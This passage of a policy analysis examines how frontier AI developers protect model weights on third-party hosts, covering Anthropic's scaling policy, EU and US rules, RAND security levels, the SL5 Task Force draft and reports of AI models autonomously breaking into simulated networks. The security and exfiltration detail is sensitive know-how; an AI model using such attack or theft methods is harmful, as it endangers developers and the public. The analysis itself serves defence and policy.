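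To settle the question, an independent tester would need to know how Anthropic's hosts store and release the keys, and who can open the racks and change the entry records. The tester would then need permission to attack a working server with the host's help. Anthropic has not published the results of any such test.

### Whether a host would try

Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a team capable of this kind of theft. He thought it about 6% likely that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within the following year. Both numbers are guesses that he did not derive from data.

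He also sketched the conditions under which stealing weights might pay. If 30% of a company's share price depended on having the best model, and stolen weights raised its chance of having it by ten percentage points, the theft would be worth 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, exposure would have to cost the company more than 30% of its value for the expected loss to exceed the expected gain.

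The entrepreneur Max Hodak considered this absurd. He argued that Microsoft would lose far more by getting caught than it could gain, and that the executives would risk prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions with less to gain. The comparison shows that a large company can commit a serious crime, but not how often one would steal from a major customer.

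The lack of any publicly confirmed theft from a host is weak evidence about whether Habryka's 6% figure was reasonable, because the figure already implied that an attempt was unlikely, and a successful one might have stayed secret. His guess also covered only three hosts, and Anthropic has since started renting from SpaceX, a rival with no known stake in Anthropic.

### How Anthropic's 2026 policy words it

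Anthropic rewrote its whole scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections. It no longer contains the detailed ASL-3 standard, has no separate clause on weights in third-party environments, and does not define an insider. It does require the official responsible for the policy to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it.

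Anthropic now gives the details in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic still listed corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers and still excluded sophisticated insiders under the same definition. The report does not include the clarification that Karnofsky had said he would push for.

Anthropic's reason for excluding sophisticated insiders changed. In May 2025, it said that its models did not warrant protection against them. In February 2026, it said that defending against them required security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The second statement matters to hosts because it describes a gap in Anthropic's defenses as well as a judgment about risk.

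Most of the ten controls that Anthropic highlighted in that report restrict its own staff or anyone using their accounts. For example, a second employee must approve access to model weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to the systems that store the weights. These controls help against a hacker with a stolen password, but a host's technician working at an open server rack would bypass several of them without needing an Anthropic account.

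Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again placed sophisticated insiders and the most capable states out of scope, and said that no frontier developer could currently stop them. The company also warned that its exposure was growing as it added computing from providers whose security varied in maturity. Anthropic withheld caveats about six of its ten controls from the public version, so readers cannot tell whether any of those caveats concern hosts.

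For future models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger protection, but does not commit to providing it alone. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security close to RAND's SL4 once AI can automate the work of top research teams. Companies in a credible industry-wide safety regime, however, "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". A developer could then trust Google as a host even though the two compete, but the recommendation implies that without such a regime, developers should defend against rival hosts as potential attackers.

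### Other developers' frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The table below describes the approaches of four other developers, based on the versions METR lists. Some of these may have changed since, as Anthropic's has.

| Developer | Framework | Aim for weight security | Reliance on outside hosts |
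|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Stronger controls for models it rates "High", including limits on access and outside audits | Very heavy |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | RAND levels that rise with a model's capabilities | Light, though Google rents some computing from SpaceX |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Limited access and protection against hacking for high-risk models | Partial, including CoreWeave |
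| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Protection against motivated non-state attackers | Light, since its parent company owns its chips |

None of the four frameworks appears to specify whether the host counts as an attacker, an insider or a trusted partner. This matters most for OpenAI, whose models depend on several other companies, and least for Google, which manages most of its machines itself. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave has detailed security terms, but the public cannot learn from it which threats OpenAI has accepted at its other hosts.

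Anthropic's wording drew criticism partly because it was specific enough to test. A developer that promises only "appropriate" security is harder to accuse of breaking its word, but outsiders learn less from its policy.

Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA are also on METR's list, but their frameworks concern the risks of models they develop themselves. A developer renting from Amazon therefore cannot rely on Amazon's framework to protect the developer's weights and needs equivalent duties in its contract.

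### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its "physical infrastructure". Developers have this duty even when another company owns the infrastructure. The act calls the developer, not the cloud company, the "provider".

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

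A developer that signs this chapter must state which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. It must also keep a register of every device and location that stores unpublished weights, encrypt those weights in storage and transit, and use confidential computing where appropriate. Only people who need to be there may enter the data center, and the developer must have the site inspected regularly for unauthorized people and devices. These inspections could catch small devices like those that researchers fitted to servers in the 2025 attacks, if the inspectors open the machines.

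A developer that rents its servers cannot carry out several of these measures without the host, so it has to write them into the contract. If the host refuses, the developer may be unable to follow the code. But the code allows other measures that achieve the same goal, so it does not require the developer to get every host to agree to every measure.

In Europe, the NIS2 directive separately requires cloud and data center companies to manage their security risks and report significant incidents to the authorities. It doesn't single out model weights or set a standard for protecting them, so a host could comply and still fall well short of SL4.

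### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights against theft by people inside or outside the company. The law leaves the level of protection to the developer.

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework, which also covers weight security, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The distinction matters legally because SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its published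 framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the dispute of November 2025 happened again, California's attorney general would have to look first at the wording of the compliance framework, not the policy that Habryka quoted.

As enacted, SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a developer learned that spies had copied its best model from a rented server, but nobody had been hurt, it would have no duty under this provision to tell the state. Some descriptions suggest a stronger duty. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, written while the law was still a bill, lists leaks of weights among the incidents that developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases.

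New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state makes a company responsible for another developer's weights merely because it rents out the servers, so Google and Microsoft may have duties for their own models but not for hosting Claude or ChatGPT.

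| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires for weights | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed | A stated security goal and specific protections | Five days after learning of a serious breach |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published framework that covers weight security | 15 days, if the theft led to death or injury |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A published framework similar to California's | 72 hours for incidents the act covers |

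### Federal rules

The United States apparently has no federal law that sets a general security standard for model weights. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome, but an executive order cannot repeal those laws by itself. Anthropic has argued that Congress should not override state laws unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's proposal.

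The federal government came closest to regulating hosts in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued an export rule that restricted the transfer abroad of the most advanced unpublished weights. The rule also would have made hosts directly responsible for security, because data center companies had to meet security conditions to get broad permission to install American AI chips in other countries. The department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

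Federal securities rules could still make a theft public. Under requirements adopted in 2023, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The requirements cover systems the company uses as well as those it owns, so a publicly traded developer could have to disclose a theft from a rented data center. The host would have to disclose the incident only if it was material to the host, and the loss of one customer's model might not be material to a company the size of Amazon.

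## Whether the highest security levels can be reached on hosted infrastructure

No law requires a developer to reach SL4 or SL5, but Anthropic expects the industry to need something close to SL4 eventually, and it has already signed 20-year leases. A developer can rewrite its own software at any time, but it needs the host's agreement to change the host's building, staff or chips, and some SL5 requirements are beyond the host's power too.

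### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require from a host

RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks a developer needs for each level, and warns that the lists are rough benchmarks, not a compliance standard. A developer can implement many of the SL3 measures without its host's help. It can make employees use the weights only through software that prevents bulk copying, let no more than 20 people make a full copy, and require two people to approve changes to sensitive code.

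A cooperative host can meet the remaining SL3 requirements in an ordinary building. The weights should sit on machines not shared with other organizations, in a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. RAND's example is Amazon's GovCloud, "not standard AWS". Every route from a public area to the servers should pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. The guards should work for the developer or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, and someone should search the premises for unauthorized devices about once a month. Critical security updates, including firmware, should reach production systems within seven days. Most of the neoclouds that SemiAnalysis tested patched monthly or less often, which is too slow to meet that deadline.

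Ordinary cloud service is probably not enough for SL4. The developer's servers need at least their own room, and RAND suspected in 2024 that only "a more boutique service" from a cloud company could isolate them properly. Guards and locks should prevent even two people acting together from getting in without further approval. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the servers, and the enclaves must resist physical attack.

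RAND also says that third parties must never have access to the weights or to the protected area around them. Taken literally, this would bar a host's technicians from that area, which is hard to reconcile with allowing a boutique cloud service. The two are compatible only if the developer's own staff make the repairs or the host's technicians count as part of the developer's vetted workforce.

SL4 also limits how much data can leave the protected area. RAND suggests using hardware, such as low-capacity cables, to cap the yearly output at perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. For a model of one terabyte, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so the protected area could send out about 400 tokens a second, enough to serve 40 people at a time if each received 10 a second. The limit grows with the size of the model, but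 even a ten-terabyte model could serve only 400 people at once.

A developer could serve more people by creating many smaller protected areas, each with its own copy of the model and its own output limit. But a thief who controlled 20 of them could take 5% of the weights from each and have a full copy within a year. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. For a popular chatbot, the arithmetic supports the view that they would harm legitimate use.

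At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection or inside sealed weight modules, which do not exist yet. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and inspectors check the machines about once a week for drilled holes or swapped cables. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. This conclusion applied to every developer, including those that own their buildings.

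RAND does not divide its measures between developers and hosts, so the division below is an inference from how each arrangement works. A good contract could change some of the entries. "Developer" means the developer can act alone, and "host" means the developer needs the host's cooperation.

| Level | Measure | Hyperscaler cloud | Neocloud bare metal | Single-tenant leased site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
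| SL3 | Software that prevents bulk copying, few people with access | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| SL3 | Machines and network reserved for sensitive work | Host | Host | Developer, if the lease is exclusive |
| SL3 | Firmware fixes within seven days | Host | Host | Whoever runs the servers |
| SL3 | Independent guards, monthly searches for devices | Host | Host and its landlord | Developer, if the lease allows it |
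| SL4 | Separate room, capped output | Host, as a special service | Host, perhaps in a different building | Developer, with the right design |
| SL4 | No third parties in the protected area | Conflicts with the host's usual role | Conflicts with the host's usual role | Developer, if its own staff make repairs |
| SL4 | Enclaves that resist physical attack | Different chip | Different chip | Different chip |
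| SL5 | Network with no outside connection | Different building or an isolated region | Different building | Developer, with the right design |
| SL5 | Construction to intelligence-agency standards | Different building | Different building | Host, before construction |
| SL5 | Sealed weight module | Different chip | Different chip | Different chip |
| SL5 | Vetting as thorough as a state's | Legal power | Legal power | Legal power |

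A single-tenant leased site does best on rooms, networks and guards because the developer can specify them before construction. The entries on chips and vetting are the same in every column because a developer that leaves the cloud still has to buy chips from the same few makers and still cannot investigate its employees as a government can.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The most detailed public plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025. According to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its team includes Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the project's standard. They thank contributors including security chiefs from OpenAI and Fluidstack and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though these contributors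 may not endorse the whole draft. Fluidstack, which builds sites for Anthropic, therefore knows what SL5 might require.

The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can use techniques years ahead of public knowledge and draw on a state's existing access and infrastructure. The typical user would be a developer close to fully automating AI research. The protected network therefore covers training and internal use but not service to the public. A developer could not offer its SL5 models to customers over the internet, and any models it did offer that way would have to run elsewhere, at a lower level of security.

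The protected network has no connection to any outside network. Links between its sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", which in this draft are isolated groups of machines, not the protected areas inside a processor. Only tested and signed code can run there, and engineers cannot write and run code interactively. Hardware limits outgoing data so tightly that even an undetected thief could not remove the weights in a useful amount of time.

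Each weight enclave must fit inside a single facility and cannot have a direct network link to another enclave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible. A developer with a dozen hosts would then have to choose one site with enough chips for the whole training run.

The draft's requirements for the building are adapted from ICD 705, the standard that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle highly sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, including where pipes and cables pass through. The building has no windows except where safety rules require them, and every entrance has a mantrap. Shielding stops electronic signals from leaking out, since an attacker outside could learn something from them. Guards must respond to an alarm within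 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the secrets.

Two people with the highest of five vetting levels must be present in the protected area at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' repair staff, must have a continuous escort with the same vetting, and everything they do must be logged. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs for a single area, not counting escorts. A large cluster has failed parts to replace every day, so the escorts could easily outnumber that basic crew. They would also need enough technical skill to recognize sabotage, which many of Microsoft's digital escorts lacked.

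Finally, the draft requires AI chips that can exclude the host computer, meaning the server's main processor and its software. The chip must control which parts of its memory the server can read, even if an intruder has full control of the server. It must also encrypt its traffic with other chips, detect tampering, run only signed code, and block attacks that combine several permitted operations to leak the weights. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC removes the user's need to trust the main processor, but current commercial chips do not meet the full requirements.

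### Ready by 2028 or 2029

The Task Force does not expect developers to work under these conditions permanently. It wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on slow preparations, such as constructing buildings, ordering chips and setting up vetting programs. Chip makers need years of notice because they have to include the security features before a design is final.

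This is a reasonable compromise, since SL5 rules would slow research and a developer may not need them yet. At a hosted site, though, six months will be enough only if the shielded rooms and the right chips are already in place and the host's technicians have been vetted. A developer that starts negotiating for these when it decides to activate SL5 will almost certainly miss the deadline.

Vetting is the biggest open question about staff. Under the draft, each employee completes a "Private SF-86", modeled on the form for US security clearance applicants. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and people who know them. At the highest level, the employer repeats the screening every 13 months. But a private company can consult only the records it may lawfully obtain, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors its staff. Thiergart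 and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances. They leave open whether it is strong enough or whether the government has to help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

RAND's experts estimated a greater than 80% chance that a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states could bribe or otherwise recruit someone at a typical target. For ordinary state operations and organized crime groups, they estimated 60% to 80%. These are rough averages of opinion, but they suggest that a developer should plan for a bribed technician instead of hoping to screen out every one, which makes the two-person rule and the chips more important than the questionnaire.

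Under the draft, the organization's chief security officer or the site's security manager decides whether a site meets the standard. The draft raises the question of whether such self-certification means much compared with government accreditation. The problem is worse at a hosted site, where the security manager may work for the host, which would then be certifying itself. A developer should insist on appointing the security manager or bring in an outside assessor.

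### What classified cloud regions rely on

Cloud companies already store classified information for US agencies, which is the best evidence that outside companies can host SL5 systems. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are approved to hold information classified up to Secret, at Impact Level 6, and Amazon also runs cloud regions for Top Secret work. These agencies face the same foreign intelligence services as AI developers. If they can trust a cloud company's staff and buildings, perhaps developers can too. The Task Force plans to build its full standard on the Impact Level 6 requirements.

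These regions depend on government powers that an AI developer lacks. The state vets the staff, using investigators with access to official records. It can also warn a host about a specific foreign operation, because its intelligence agencies are watching the attackers. Government users and their contractors can buy encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies to a higher standard than the commercial devices in the SL5 draft. They may also be able to get chips from approved suppliers through the government's Trusted Foundry program, which is closed to private companies without government contracts.

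State vetting can miss spies too. RAND's list of real cases includes Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. Both had security clearances. Strict staff rules can also fail in practice, as Microsoft's digital escorts showed.

Classified regions use dedicated sites with separate networks, and their customers accept waiting while officials review new software or hardware. Researchers who train frontier models change their code constantly and may need to fix a fault within hours to avoid leaving thousands of chips idle. If every change had to be reviewed and signed first, they would run fewer experiments and fall behind competitors with looser rules.

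In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart argues that frontier developers could not work with only US citizens, because noncitizens make up a very large share of their technical staff. She thinks that clearances take too long for the industry, that the strict division of information common in government would reduce productivity too much, and that few top engineers would move to a remote site to be near the machines. She favors adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones where necessary.

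An AI developer that rents from a competitor, as Anthropic does from Google, has more reason to distrust its host's management than the government does in a classified region. The government does not compete with Amazon or Microsoft, and it can prosecute their executives. Security clearances are meant to identify people who might betray the United States, not people who would follow an order from their American employer to copy a competitor's model. Cleared staff would therefore protect Anthropic much better against Chinese or Russian intelligence than against Google's management.

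Classified regions therefore show that hosting does not by itself rule out very strong security. They are better evidence that a finished model can be run securely than that a new one can be trained securely, because a finished model changes less often and fewer people need to work on it. A developer could seek a classified contract to obtain the missing government powers, but officials would then influence which of its researchers could work on its most advanced models.

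### Why the top levels are harder with a host

RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If the host runs the door locks, cameras, firmware checks and repair logs, its management can undermine all four at once. They may still be independent against an outside hacker, but they count as only one layer against the host. The developer has to build the other layers itself, using encryption, chips that block access by the host computer, and records that the host cannot alter.

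Companies are also building sites before the rules are settled. The SL5 draft does not yet specify whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how much shielding the racks need. Anthropic's campus in Kentucky is expected to deliver its first capacity in the second half of 2027, so its designers cannot wait for a final version. Adding an unbroken shielded barrier to a finished hall would mean reworking every opening for power, cooling and cables, either while the machines are running or during an expensive shutdown.

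A developer can reduce this risk by having one hall at each important site built to the strictest plausible reading of the draft. That would be cheaper than shielding a whole campus, and the developer could use the hall for ordinary work before needing SL5. But the hall might still fail the final standard, and the developer would have paid for features it never used.

Shared building systems create further difficulties. The draft requires special power equipment because an attacker who measures a building's electricity use might learn what the computers inside are doing. A landlord that supplies several tenants from the same system can easily take such measurements. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate protected areas that share power, cooling or fire suppression. Under a strict rule, each protected area might need its own systems, even on a campus with only one developer.

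A leased SL5 site may still be possible, because the landlord's role can shrink. The draft allows the same building to contain areas with no network path to protected information. A landlord could run the generators and cooling plant from those areas and never enter the server hall, while the developer's own vetted staff did all the work inside the hall. This would differ considerably from Anthropic Direct, where partners manage the buildings and repair servers. The developer would have to recruit and vet hundreds of technicians, guards and escorts, or persuade the operator to let it vet the operator's staff.

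SL5 is therefore plausible in a building that someone else owns, if suitable chips become available and the government helps with vetting. It is much less plausible on machines run by another company's staff, and least plausible in a shared data center. More hosts could reach SL4, because a hyperscaler could set aside a separate hall and keep its own staff out of it, but SL4 also won't be possible until there are enclaves that resist physical attack.

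A developer that owned all its infrastructure would still need government help. Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems as the top priority, ahead of any technical measure, and partnerships between government and industry sixth. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national effort to reach SL5. A government could start by vetting the technicians at a few important sites, which would be useful whether the developer or a host employed them.

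### Where developers stand now

Developers do not publish a security level, so outsiders must rely on informed guesses. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and that some were much further behind.

About a year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged frontier companies to be broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with a few measures that approach SL4. For example, some of Anthropic's systems run only approved programs, and the company limits outgoing data, though through network settings instead of the hardware that RAND recommends. The essay also described Anthropic's basic security as weak. In March 2026, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it, and the source code of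 Claude Code later became public by mistake. Neither error exposed model weights, but a company that makes such mistakes may also misconfigure the settings that protect the weights.

The two estimates suggest progress of perhaps one level in a year. Different people made them without publishing a test or scoring method, so the gap may partly reflect differences in judgment. RAND expects the cost and effort to rise steeply from one level to the next, so progress may slow.

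Both estimates are for developers, not hosts, and a developer is only as secure as its weakest host. The ordinary cloud regions where Claude is available also fall short of RAND's SL3 list, which calls for something like GovCloud. Anthropic may make up for this with other safeguards, but some sites that hold frontier weights in late 2026 probably don't meet SL3.

### AI is making attacks cheaper

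Because RAND's security levels depend on the attacker, defenses that stay the same can fall to a lower level as attackers improve, and AI is speeding up that improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's test of a small, weakly defended network.

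By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a much harder network, called Zero Energy. It had stronger security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

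The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A well-run cloud company has people watching for intruders around the clock. The result does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hyperscaler, but the attack costs so little that an attacker could try hundreds of hosts and need only one to be careless.

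Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured how often models could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. The best human hackers, including those who work for the most capable states, probably still have an advantage on the most difficult targets.

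Real attackers already use these methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency says AI makes attackers faster and more persistent and lowers their costs, largely because they can combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models. Open models run without a developer's safeguards. The AI Security Institute found in another report that open models now trail the best closed models in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, but it would not predict whether they would match the most recent jumps in ability.

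For hosts, this means that a criminal group may soon be able to attack networks with a skill that RAND in 2024 expected only from states. Meeting the SL3 list may then no longer be enough to stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. The cyber security agency also reports that none of the weaknesses used in these attacks are new, so a host that installs fixes within days, isolates its management network and removes old accounts can still block many of the attacks that take the least effort. AI has helped less with attacks that need a person inside the building, because the attackers still have to find a technician who will take the risk.
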